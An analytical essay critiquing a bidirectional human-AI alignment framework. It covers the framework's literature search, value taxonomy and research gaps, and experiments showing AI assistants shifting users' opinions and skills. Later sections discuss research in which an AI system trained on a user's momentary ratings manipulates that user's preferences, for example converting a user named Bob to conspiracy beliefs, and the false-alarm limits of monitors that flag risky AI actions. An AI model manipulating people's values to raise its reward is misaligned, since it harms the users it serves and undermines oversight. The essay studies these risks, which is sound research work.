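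A shorter version of the preprint has 243 references, which don't include the papers by Langosco, Hubinger or Zhu and their colleagues, or any title on value sensitive design. That version cites only part of the corpus, so these works are probably, but not certainly, missing from the full 411. Caution is warranted because anyone relying on the written criteria would have wrongly concluded that the paper by Carroll and colleagues was missing.

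### How a filter can create a gap

The topics that the review calls underexplored include implicit feedback, which is evidence of what people want, inferred from their behaviour. The search left out several of the fields that rely on implicit feedback most.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which the kitchen has onions and tomatoes, and onion soup is the best way to score points. One player dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. She doesn't tell her AI partner about this preference, so it has to infer it from her moves. An agent trained with an earlier method, which uses a pool of simulated partners, still added onions to her tomatoes, making mixed soups that were worth nothing. The paper proposes adding partners with a wider range of preferences to the pool, including preferences that lower the score.

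That is a study of implicit feedback, though it doesn't use the term, and it falls under two exclusions: the one for games and the one for training by self-play or with a population of partners. Inverse reinforcement learning, the starting point for the paperclip game, uses implicit feedback by definition. Much of that work involves robots or simulated worlds, and much of it has appeared at ICML or at robotics conferences. Developers of recommender systems learn what people like from their clicks and viewing times, and they have their own conferences, none of which is on the list.

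Leaving out these fields could make a topic look more neglected than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the 411 papers, or about 5%, used implicit feedback, and that the excluded fields contained another 60 such papers. Including them would raise the share to about 17%. Nobody has counted the excluded papers, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

The same exclusions also remove evidence of people and AI adapting to each other, which is the review's main interest. For *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), researchers trained agents to cope with different conventions, the habits partners settle into when a task can be shared in several equally good ways. Simulation couldn't test their Overcooked agents well, because people do unpredictable things such as adapting to their partners, so the researchers had 25 people play with four agents and rate them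 on a seven-point scale. In one kitchen, people who played with an expert human scored 3.25 on average, and only one of the four agents, CoMeDi, did better ($p = 0.045$).

The researchers then looked at whether people played by different conventions. Out of 5,000 situations that CoMeDi met while playing with people, 2,349 matched one convention with a probability above 50%. Although the study takes place in a game, an HCI researcher would recognise most of it, including the real users, the survey and the analysis of how people behaved.

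The review describes implicit feedback as underexplored "in existing research work", without limiting the claim to text-based AI or the listed conferences. Shen and colleagues could defend the narrower claim that few papers on text-based AI at those conferences use implicit feedback, and they might well be right. That would be worth knowing, because people who use chatbots reveal a lot through what they rephrase, copy or abandon. But the research may already exist in work on robots and games, in which case the useful advice to chatbot developers would be to read that work.

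Shen and colleagues observe that HCI researchers use sketches, locations and other varied signals, while NLP and machine-learning researchers rely mostly on numbers and text. The review's exclusion of papers on vision, speech and robotics weakens this comparison, because those are the fields where machine-learning researchers would be most likely to use the other signals.

### The authors' defence

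Shen and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They acknowledge limitations in how they filtered papers, and list the scope of the sample first. They aimed to build a framework from a representative set of key studies, not to collect every paper, which they consider impossible in a field that grows so quickly. They also argue that the results carry over to other kinds of AI, and that their list of values and their account of how people evaluate AI systems would apply just as well to vision and robotics.

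This is a fairly convincing defence of the framework, because one good example is enough to justify a category. If the team had missed fifty papers on trust in AI, the framework would still have a category for trust. But a narrow search can leave out a whole category. Reading the AI ethics conferences afterwards was a reasonable way to look for missing categories, though the team had no systematic check for them outside the fields it searched.

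The defence doesn't work for the counts, because reviewers can call a topic underexplored only if topics appear in their sample roughly as often as they do in the literature. A selection of key studies isn't such a sample, even when the people who chose it know the field well. The claim that the results carry over to robotics is also hard to test, because the team tried to exclude papers about robots from the corpus.

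Shen and colleagues say that the papers and the team came mostly from computing, and they name cognitive science, psychology, and science and technology studies (which examines how technology and society shape each other) as disciplines they didn't cover properly. They expect the framework to extend naturally to these fields. In the next paragraph, however, they list social science among the domains the corpus spans. The missing disciplines matter most for the second direction, aligning humans to AI. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people learn to trust a source of advice and how their preferences change with experience, and they publish most of that work in journals the team did not search.

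## The framework: two directions, four questions and the gaps it counted

Shen and colleagues sorted their corpus into two directions. Aligning AI to humans means building human specifications into how AI is trained, steered and customised, which they regard as conventional alignment research. Aligning humans to AI means helping people, individually and as a society, to understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to AI. They want researchers to give the two equal weight. "Humans" includes people who never use an AI system but are affected by one, such as a job applicant whose letter was rejected by a program.

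Four research questions organise the literature:

1. Which human values have researchers studied for alignment, and how do people specify them?
2. How can developers build those values into AI?
3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI?
4. How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI?

Questions 1 and 2 are about aligning AI to humans, and questions 3 and 4 are about aligning humans to AI. Question 4 covers AI's effects on people, which the team's selection questions had left out.

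The wording of the human side later changed. In the abstract of the NeurIPS position paper, Shen and colleagues write of aligning humans "with" AI, which they explain as supporting "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation". The abstract leaves out understanding and critique, which came first in the 2024 definition. This makes the human side sound more like adjustment to whatever AI companies produce, which critics of the idea object to.

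### A writing assistant, question by question

Suppose a tenants' charity gives its caseworkers an AI assistant that drafts letters to landlords. One caseworker wants her letters to be firm, accurate and civil.

Question 1 is how she communicates this. She could rate drafts or write down rules. ConstitutionMaker, a 2024 system by Savvas Petridis (a member of the review team) and others, turns a user's criticisms of a chatbot into written principles. If she complains that a draft reads like a threat, the rule might be to state only the legal deadline. TaleBrush, built for fiction, lets a writer sketch a line showing how a character's luck should rise and fall, then generates a story to match. These are all explicit feedback, because the user knows she is giving it. She also gives implicit feedback whenever she throws a draft away or rephrases a request. Sunghyun Park and colleagues used such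 signals in 2021 to improve a large conversational assistant. With simulated feedback, a language model gives opinions in the caseworker's place.

Question 2 is about how the developer uses all this. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023), Zonghai Yao and colleagues trained a summarising model on the changes people made to summaries. The charity's developer could do the same with letters, since every corrected draft comes with the version she rejected. The developer could instead leave the trained model unchanged and put her rules into its instructions each time she uses it, which Shen and colleagues call working at the inference stage. They also include evaluation under question 2, whether the developer runs an automatic test or asks caseworkers to read the letters.

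Question 3 is about her side of the exchange. If the draft cites a housing regulation, she has to judge whether the regulation exists and applies. ConvXAI, a 2023 system by Hua Shen and others, lets people writing scientific papers ask an AI assistant to explain itself in conversation. The same design would let the caseworker ask why the letter cites that regulation. The question also covers her trust, because a good explanation should make her rely on the assistant more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

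Question 4 covers how AI affects the caseworker's work and other people. Some of the research is about collaboration. AngleKindling, another system that Petridis led, helps journalists find angles for stories, so the AI contributes ideas before there is any text to correct. Other research measures effects. In a 2024 study by Zhuoyan Li and colleagues, AI assistance changed how people wrote and what they thought of writing. After a year, the caseworker may no longer write first drafts herself, and landlords who have never used the assistant may learn to ignore letters that all sound alike.

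Her new habits then affect the feedback she gives, which leads back to question 1. The word "bidirectional" refers to this loop, which connects what would otherwise be two lists of topics. The studies above don't demonstrate the loop, since each covers only one part of it, with different tools and different users.

### Why values, rather than instructions or preferences

All four steps depend on what the assistant is supposed to aim for. Shen and colleagues take six candidates from Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. These can conflict, as with the betting offers. Suppose the caseworker types "make it stronger".

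An assistant that follows the instruction literally might only add capital letters. One that follows her intention writes a letter more likely to get the boiler repaired. One that follows the preferences her behaviour reveals may write a furious letter, because she tends to accept furious drafts late in the day. Desires, in this scheme, are what she would want if she were rational and well informed, so an assistant that served them would avoid an angry tone if it knew that landlords ignore angry letters. Interests concern what is best for her, and values concern what is morally right.

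The main argument for the sixth is that the first five all refer to the user alone. The caseworker might tell the assistant to invent a gas leak to get a faster repair. She might mean it, and be right that it would work and that nobody would find out. An assistant aligned with her instructions, intentions or informed desires would have no reason to refuse. Only an assistant aligned with values would have to consider the landlord, or the tenant next door whose real gas leak then has to wait. According to Shen and colleagues, Gabriel weighed the limitations of all six and concluded that values are currently the best available goal.

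Shen and colleagues address whose values AI should align with by proposing "pluralistic human values" rather than looking for one true moral theory. Under this approach, AI takes account of the different views of the individuals and groups it affects, directly or indirectly. They draw partly on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision.

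Values are the most defensible of the six goals and the hardest to use. A developer can easily check whether a letter is under 200 words, as instructed, but sensible people can disagree about whether it treats the landlord fairly. The corpus includes papers on all six goals, although the framework's questions mention only values. A paper about following instructions can therefore count as research on building values into AI, which makes the field look more advanced than it is.

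### Sixty-nine values in twelve types

To make "values" more specific, Shen and colleagues took ten motivational types in four higher-order groups from Schwartz's theory. They added a fifth group, "Desired Values for AI Tools", with two more types. The resulting 12 types contain 69 example values.

| Higher-order group | Motivational types | Some example values | Values listed | Values with no paper |
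|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Privacy, curiosity, pleasure | 15 | 5 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Capability, wealth, ambition | 11 | 4 |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Family security, politeness, humility | 17 | 12 |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Honesty, loyalty, equality | 20 | 8 |
| Desired values for AI tools | Usability, human-likeness | Adaptability, transparency | 6 | 0 |

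The last column combines 26 values that Shen and colleagues marked as unstudied with three (pleasure, enjoying life and self-indulgence) for which they list no paper. There are no papers on 12 of the 17 conservation values, compared with 17 of the 46 values in Schwartz's other three groups. The preference for English-language work may explain some of this difference. Loyalty and protecting the environment, which Shen and colleagues single out as overlooked, are both in the self-transcendence group.

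The blanks are hard to interpret because the list mixes values that people hold with qualities they want in a machine. Obedience is blank, even though getting models to follow instructions was among the most heavily studied problems in the field, with hundreds of papers. But there may well have been no papers on obedience as something a person values in her own life and might want an assistant to respect. Honesty has the reverse problem, since much of the research on it concerns whether models state facts correctly. The paper listed for "freedom" and "choose own goals" is a survey of what the public thinks about rights for AI and robots.

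Power shows why the distinction matters. It is one of Schwartz's types because many people want status and control, but Shen and colleagues elsewhere give power-seeking as an example of something undesirable in an AI system. Both are reasonable, but a developer who read the table as a list of goals for AI would make a serious mistake by including power. The health entry is a simpler mistake, left blank in the table even though the text cites a language model for mental-health support as an example of research on conservation values.

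People also rank their values. Schwartz held that the relative importance of competing values guides a person's actions, and Shen and colleagues agree that a value system is more than a list. The caseworker and her manager may both believe in honesty and loyalty to tenants but disagree about which should take priority when the two conflict. An assistant could not learn of this disagreement from the table.

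### Does usability belong beside benevolence and security?

Schwartz's definition of a value, which Shen and colleagues quote, provides a test. A value is a belief about desirable end states or modes of conduct that applies across situations, guides how someone chooses or judges behaviour, people and events, and is ranked against that person's other values.

Benevolence easily fits the definition. Someone who holds it tries to treat the people close to her well, at home and at work, and thinks less of those who don't. Security also fits, as a state that people want for their families and their country. Usability fits much less well. The caseworker prefers software that is easy to use and may choose a product for that reason, but she wouldn't judge a colleague or an election by usability. It describes a product, whereas the definition is about ways to live. She also wants it mostly as a means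 to something else, such as getting the letter out on time. This last objection is weak on its own, because Schwartz's list includes wealth, which people also want mostly as a means to other things.

Shen and colleagues had to change Schwartz's theory to fit usability in. Schwartz traced values to the needs of individuals, the needs of groups, and what people require to coordinate with each other. Shen and colleagues redefined the third source as what people expect from AI as a tool. They kept the label "interaction", but it now refers to a person using a product rather than to dealings between people, each of whom has values.

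Human-likeness is an odder addition. It means resemblance to human intelligence and behaviour, and transparency is one of its three examples, yet nobody can look inside a colleague's mind to see her reasons. People want transparency from AI partly because it isn't human. Shen and colleagues themselves say that checking an AI system for honesty may require inspecting its internal workings, a stricter standard than anyone applies to humans.

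The fifth group shouldn't count as evidence about which values researchers have covered. The team added it after reading the corpus, to hold topics it had found there, so unsurprisingly it is the only group with no blanks. It is still useful as an index, because HCI researchers had published a lot about what people want from AI tools and a review of the literature needs a category for that work. Listing convenience and privacy on the same page also helps designers, who constantly have to weigh one against the other.

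### The topics that came out as underexplored

For their wider count, Shen and colleagues plotted how many papers dealt with each part of the framework, but they give no numbers when they discuss the chart. They call implicit feedback "largely under-explored", human evaluation "much less explored" than automatic evaluation, and auditing "not fully explored". They set no threshold for these labels, so a reader of the discussion can't tell whether implicit feedback appeared in 2% of the relevant papers or 20%.

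Under aligning AI to humans, they report these gaps:

- Most papers on how people specify values used explicit feedback, and few used implicit or simulated feedback.
- Few dealt with developing or customising a model while people are using it, whether through interaction or at the inference stage.
- Researchers evaluated models automatically far more often than they had people do it.

The finding on evaluation is probably the most reliable. The search covered the main language-model conferences, where both kinds of evaluation appear, so there is no obvious reason the filter would have removed more of one than the other. If anything, the criteria favoured papers involving people, so the true imbalance could be larger. The finding on implicit feedback is probably less reliable, because the team excluded several fields that depend on it.

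The number of papers counted as simulated feedback depends partly on how the category is defined. The example given for written principles is Constitutional AI, which coders could equally label simulated feedback because a model stands in for a human rater. They could give a paper more than one label, but the count also depends on whether they did so in cases like this one.

The best-argued gap under aligning humans to AI is the shortage of research on AI literacy, the general skills people need to understand, use and critique AI. Shen and colleagues found many papers on explaining a particular decision and few on teaching these skills. The caseworker might learn from an explanation why a letter cites a particular regulation. If she were AI literate, she would know that language models sometimes invent regulations, and she would look this one up before reading any explanation. Unlike the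 explanation, that knowledge would still be useful with the next assistant the charity buys.

They also found that most studies of collaboration treated AI as an assistant less capable than the person using it, and they thought this might change. If an assistant knows housing law better than the caseworker, she can no longer find its mistakes by comparing its letter with the one she would have written.

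The other two gaps are auditing AI for a range of ethical values, and AI's effects on society and society's reactions to it. The count is weak evidence for these gaps, because much of the research on them appears outside computing or at ethics conferences, which the team read only as a supplement. A count also can't show how many papers a topic needs. Auditing might need ten times as many, or the existing ones might be enough if regulators read them.

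Shen and colleagues name three gaps in the abstract of the position paper: long-term interaction design, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding. These are broader than the 2024 topics and harder to check by counting papers. A coder can decide whether a paper uses implicit feedback, but it is much less clear what would count as a contribution to mutual understanding.

### Ratings in one field and sketches in the other

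Shen and colleagues contrasted the numbers and text used in machine learning with the richer signals used in HCI, although HCI researchers also used text and some machine-learning researchers inferred feedback from behaviour. Shen and colleagues still concluded that AI developers make too little use of signals such as sketches and visualisations, and that HCI researchers seldom study ratings and rankings.

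The comparison involves two stages of a system's life as well as two fields. Ratings and rankings came mostly from training, when developers are building datasets. The richer signals came mostly from use, when people are trying to make a story or a diagram with a finished model. Shen and colleagues separate the stages in their chart, but the fields are so unevenly spread across them that it is hard to tell whether field or stage matters more. HCI researchers might also choose rankings if they had to collect 50,000 judgments quickly.

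Machine-learning researchers turn the interactions they collect into training data, whereas HCI researchers analyse them to learn how people behave. A ranking suits training well because it goes straight into the reward model's formula. In TaleBrush, a writer sketches a line to express what she wants to happen in the story, so the sketch works as a command. It doesn't record whether she liked the result. To train on sketches, a developer would have to record the sketch, the resulting story and whether the writer kept it, which combines explicit with implicit feedback. That project seems promising, and more specific than a general call for richer signals.

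The neglect of ratings in HCI may be the more useful of the two findings, because HCI researchers already know how to test rating screens and could do so without persuading anybody to adopt a new kind of data.

### Three challenges and a division of labour

Shen and colleagues derive three challenges from the gaps, ordered from near-term to long-term, each with work in both directions. They call the near-term challenge the "Specification Game", meaning the problem of defining goals precisely enough, which is broader than specification gaming.

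| Challenge | Aligning AI to humans | Aligning humans to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Combine people's values by democratic methods, and turn them into data and algorithms for training | Design interfaces that draw out values people find hard to state, including from their behaviour |
| Co-evolution | Keep updating AI as people and society change, and forecast those changes | Help people check AI's work, use AI more capable than themselves, and study its effects on them |
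| Safeguarding co-adaptation | Break AI systems' goals into steps that people can interpret and stop | Train people to spot and interrupt risky actions, with dashboards and automatic monitors |

The columns don't quite match the definitions. Question 1, how people specify their values, belongs to aligning AI to humans. The list of challenges puts interfaces for specifying values under aligning humans to AI, although they change the AI system rather than the person. A dashboard for stopping a risky action also leaves the person's values and habits much as they were. Shen and colleagues explain why in a caption that equates aligning AI to humans with AI-centred research and aligning humans to AI with human-centred research. So the framework sorts some work by who adapts and some by which field does it. A complaint that researchers neglect "aligning humans to AI" could therefore mean that they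 rarely study how people change, or that they rarely read HCI papers.

The work proposed under specification includes a technical suggestion that runs into trouble. To convert varied human values into a form suitable for training, Shen and colleagues suggest developing algorithms such as the Bradley-Terry model or the Elo rating system. Bradley-Terry is the formula that preference training already uses to turn raters' choices into scores. Elo, which chess players use, has the same form in different units:

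$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Both reduce everyone's choices to one score per answer. Suppose 60% of caseworkers prefer blunt letters and 40% prefer gentle ones. Bradley-Terry gives blunt letters a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and Elo gives them a lead of about 70 points. The model then trains on that score, with the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If it originally wrote both styles equally often, the best policy under that objective is to write blunt letters with probability

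$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.41/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this comes to 60%, which matches the caseworkers. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 98%, so the minority almost never get the letters they want. The disagreement appears in the scores only as a slightly higher score for the majority's preference, and training can make the model choose that preference almost every time.

Shen and colleagues warn about this problem elsewhere, saying that training on preference datasets may favour the majority and neglect marginalised groups. Their corpus includes methods better suited to handling it. One is Group Preference Optimization, a 2023 method by Siyan Zhao and colleagues that adapts a language model to a particular group from a small number of examples. A charity could use such a method to offer both styles of letter, but it would still have to decide which groups to recognise and what to do when a letter affects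 two of them.

Democratic methods also have limits. Suppose three caseworkers each rank a blunt letter, a gentle one and a legalistic one. Two of the three might prefer blunt to gentle, two gentle to legalistic, and two legalistic to blunt. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, because blunt would have to score higher than itself. Bradley-Terry would give all three letters equal scores, as if nobody had a preference. Social choice theorists have long known about such cycles, so their field is a good place to look for help, but it has no neutral procedure that works every time.

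### Which proposals could fail a test

Shen and colleagues present these as directions for research, so it would be unfair to expect full experimental designs. But some are specific enough that an experiment could show they are wrong.

The easiest to test is an interface that lets people ask an AI system for a step-by-step justification. An experimenter could plant false regulations in half the letters, give the interface to a random half of the caseworkers, and count how many false regulations each group catches and how many real ones it rejects. The outcome isn't obvious, since Shen and colleagues cite two papers whose titles suggest different results: *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) and *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). A fluent justification for a false regulation may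 make a caseworker more likely to accept it.

Training for people who supervise AI can be tested in much the same way. The proposed training uses simulated scenarios with quick feedback, much as pilots practise for engine failure. A test would compare how often trained and untrained supervisors stop a harmful action in a scenario that neither group has seen. The test would be worth repeating some months later, since a supervisor who has watched a system behave well all that time may have stopped paying attention.

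Monitoring tools that learn an AI system's normal behaviour and flag departures from it can be scored on detections and false alarms. False alarms could easily make them impractical. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Few people would still be reading the alerts carefully by the hundredth. The proposal also assumes that normal behaviour is safe and that it stays stable long enough for a monitor to learn it. The second assumption is in tension with the call under co-evolution to keep updating the system.

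An interface that infers values from behaviour and checks its guesses as it goes can be tested if its guesses lead to predictions. The system might infer that the caseworker cares more about the tenant's privacy than about speed, and predict that she will delete medical details from the next draft even if that takes longer. Researchers could compare its predictions with those of a system that asks her for her rules. If the second system predicts her choices as well, there is little reason to track her behaviour.

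Other proposals are too loose for this. Nobody could tell when an AI system had incorporated "fully specified" human values, particularly as Shen and colleagues add that people's priorities change over their lives. The goal of using advanced AI "sustainably", without loss of jobs or purpose, gives a researcher no guidance on what to build. The proposal to forecast how human values will evolve doesn't specify which values, which population or what date. If it did, it would be a demanding test. For example, researchers could publish a forecast of how many of the charity's caseworkers will still want, in two years, to approve every letter themselves.

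## The dispute over aligning humans to AI

Most of the disagreement about aligning humans to AI is over whether to encourage, accept or try to prevent a predicted change in people. For example, if researchers forecast that caseworkers at the tenants' charity will stop wanting to approve every letter, the charity still has to decide how to respond.

No one appears to have published a critique of the bidirectional framework by name. The objections come from related work on how AI influences people.

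### Four meanings in one phrase

Under the 2024 definition, people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to AI. The caseworker could do any of these without the others, and who changes depends on the activity.

Understanding an AI assistant changes a user's beliefs about it. If she learns that it sometimes invents regulations, she concedes nothing to it, just as she would concede nothing to a colleague by learning that he is careless. Shen and colleagues have a category with an alarming name, "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI", but it mostly covers harmless changes like this one. They want people to adjust their confidence in a system to its capability and track record.

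Criticism puts pressure on the developer to change the AI. If she reports the invented regulations and the developer fixes the assistant, she herself hasn't changed. Shen and colleagues also include the criteria people use to adopt or reject AI, but it would be odd to describe someone who refuses to use an AI product as aligned with it.

Working with AI changes a worker's methods. She might outline a letter, let the assistant draft it, and then check each citation. She can drop this routine when she changes jobs, as long as she can still write a letter without help.

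Adapting to AI is the vaguest of the four. It could mean that she changes her routine, or that she comes to think tenants don't need a personal letter, because the assistant is bad at writing them. In the second case, her values, which the assistant ought to serve, have shifted toward what it can do. Shen and colleagues list regulation among society's reactions to AI, but they also list efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash", which sounds like corporate public relations.

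Defenders of the phrase can cite critique and opponents can cite adaptation, since the definition includes both. The abstract of the position paper by Shen and colleagues omits critique, probably to save space. *Human-AI Alignment*, the slides for a NeurIPS tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), had listed all four activities the day before the paper's poster session.

### The case for guiding a change that happens anyway

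Supporters point out that people change whether or not anyone plans it. The 2024 review quotes Kerstin Dautenhahn and others: "Our use of technology changes who we are and how we think". A company that trains only its model still changes its users. If nobody studies how, product teams will decide by default how users change, perhaps by choosing whatever keeps people using the product.

Supporters can also argue that the two-way approach gives people more control. According to the review, it gives people agency because they can spot and stop risky behaviour while using a system. In the CHI 2026 proposal, Shen and colleagues want people to "critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems", and they ask how collaboration with AI can preserve human agency.

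The argument for studying these changes is hard to fault, but guiding them is more open to dispute. A researcher can measure whether caseworkers are losing the ability to write letters without having a view on whether they should keep it, but someone has to decide that before a programme can guide the change. The companies that sell AI are in the best position to guide these changes, and they would profit from some of the possible decisions.

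### Experiments on people who had used AI

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on opinions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 adults in the United States to reply to a mock online discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant that argued social media was good, and 491 to write with one that argued it was bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, with hidden instructions that supplied its opinion, and suggested how to continue whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second.

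Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

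The participants then gave their own opinion in a survey. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These are small effects by the usual convention, but they came from a single task that took about six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues gave the assistant a strong slant to find out what was possible. They surveyed people in the same sitting, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

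Most participants didn't notice the slant. When the assistant argued against their view, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced, and more than half agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10% noticed the slant when the assistant shared their view. This is a difficulty for supporters who rely on critique, because the caseworker can't criticise a bias she hasn't noticed.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found a similar lack of awareness in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether a set of faces was, on average, more happy or more sad. They were slightly biased toward sad, choosing it about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose sad about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers then drifted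 toward sad in their own judgments, and the bias grew more than when people influenced each other. Because the algorithm was wrong, the drift made people worse at the task. In another experiment, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

Studies of skill can also compare people's judgments with a right answer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, and a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain some of it.

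*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had AI. A second version of the chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. Students who used it did 127% better on the practice problems, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

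The Turkish result helps the supporters' case, since it suggests that designers can influence how people change. But it was an easy case because people agree that students should be able to pass a mathematics exam, and no comparable exam exists for what a caseworker should care about.

### A toy model of meeting in the middle

The main objection is that if AI shifts people's values, people can agree with it more while it serves them worse. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates this.

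Put opinions about letters on a line. At 0, every tenant deserves a letter written individually. At 1, a standard letter is always good enough. The caseworker starts at $h = 0$, and the assistant writes as if $a = 1$. In each round she gets used to the drafts and moves toward the assistant by a share $b$ of the gap between them. The developer also retrains the assistant on her corrections, which moves it toward her by a share $c$ of the gap:

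$$h_{t+1} = h_t + b\,(a_t - h_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t - c\,(a_t - h_t)$$

The sum $c \cdot h + b \cdot a$ stays the same from round to round, because her move adds exactly what the assistant's move takes away. When the two finally meet, $h$ and $a$ are equal, so they meet at

$$\frac{c \cdot h + b \cdot a}{b + c}$$

where $h$ and $a$ are the starting positions. With $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, this comes to 0.75, so the caseworker has made three quarters of the move. If the shares are the other way round, they meet at 0.25.

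| Round | Caseworker ($b=0.3$, $c=0.1$) | Assistant | Caseworker ($b=0.1$, $c=0.3$) | Assistant | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| End | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Someone who measures only agreement can't tell whether the assistant has learned from the caseworker or the caseworker has given in to the assistant, because the agreement in the last column is the same in both cases.

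Recording who moved would help, but it wouldn't show whether the move was good. Suppose standard letters get boilers repaired just as quickly and leave her time to visit tenants. Then she was wrong at the start, and ending at 0.75 is an improvement. But if tenants with standard letters lose more of their disputes, the same move has made her worse at her job. The charity would have to look at what happens to the tenants to tell which is true.

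The imbalance is probably larger in practice than with $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$. If the developer doesn't retrain the assistant, $c$ is zero and the caseworker makes the whole move. One assistant also serves many people. Suppose two caseworkers start at 0 and 0.4, and the developer moves the assistant toward their average. With the original $b$ and $c$, all three end at 0.8, so the caseworkers no longer disagree and the variety of values that AI should respect, according to the 2024 review, is lost.

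The model leaves out a lot, since real people don't move by a fixed share each time, and they also resist, quit or listen to someone else. It still resembles some technical work. *Co-Alignment* (2025) introduces a training method in which an AI system and its partner adapt to each other, and reports a 46% improvement in "synergy" and 23% more robustness in unfamiliar conditions. The paper used simulated partners and leaves tests with real people for future work. The method limits adaptation using KL divergence, the same measure of drift that appears in preference training. Such a limit can restrict how far someone moves, but it doesn't distinguish moves toward the truth from moves away from it. The paper acknowledges that technical bounds don't settle how much influence AI should have over human thinking.

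### Which version of a person should AI serve?

The objection has a more exact form in work by alignment researchers. Micah Carroll, who led the Overcooked study from 2019, returned to the subject of people and AI with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Two of his co-authors, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had also written the 2016 paper with the game of paperclips and staples. In that game, $\theta$, which describes what the human wants, never changes. In the 2024 version, $\theta$ stands for everything that affects a person's judgment, including beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can alter it:

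$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This rule gives the probability of each next state of the world $s$ and of the person $\theta$, given their current states and the AI system's action $a_t$. The same action can now have two different scores, depending on which $\theta$ is used to score it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently would rate seeing them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100 each time. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to normal. Each version of Bob would want his own preferences to apply throughout, even while he is the other version, so no course of action is best for both.

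A system that maximises Bob's score as he feels at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Its total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further step adds another 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue roughly this objective, because they count clicks from people as they are at the time. Such a system could manipulate its users without anyone intending it.

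The obvious remedy, judging everything by what the person initially wanted, protects Bob if he starts out normal, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man named Charlie. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

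This is a problem for Shen and colleagues, who want developers to keep updating AI as people's values change. Fixed values risk lock-in, but if a system has itself changed the values it then tracks, continual updating can end up close to the objective that leads the system to convert Bob. Following a person's changing values is safe enough on its own. The incentive to manipulate appears when training rewards the system for its total score over a period long enough for it to raise that score by changing the person's values. Planning over a shorter period can help, although Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create other incentives to influence people.

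Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences change, and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded influence that people would object to, and others were so cautious that the AI system could often do nothing. More mathematics may not solve this. If the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the scores could be identical, but most parents would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that the right answer can depend on what the numbers represent. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

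*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, applies the problem to people who form relationships with AI. It cites Carroll and colleagues on the usual assumption that a person's goals are stable and come from outside the interaction. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every evening, gradually stop calling his friends and rate the chatbot more highly each month. His ratings would be sincere, but the chatbot would have helped create the need it now satisfies. Socioaffective alignment means aligning AI with human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other, including the effects on the person's social and psychological life.

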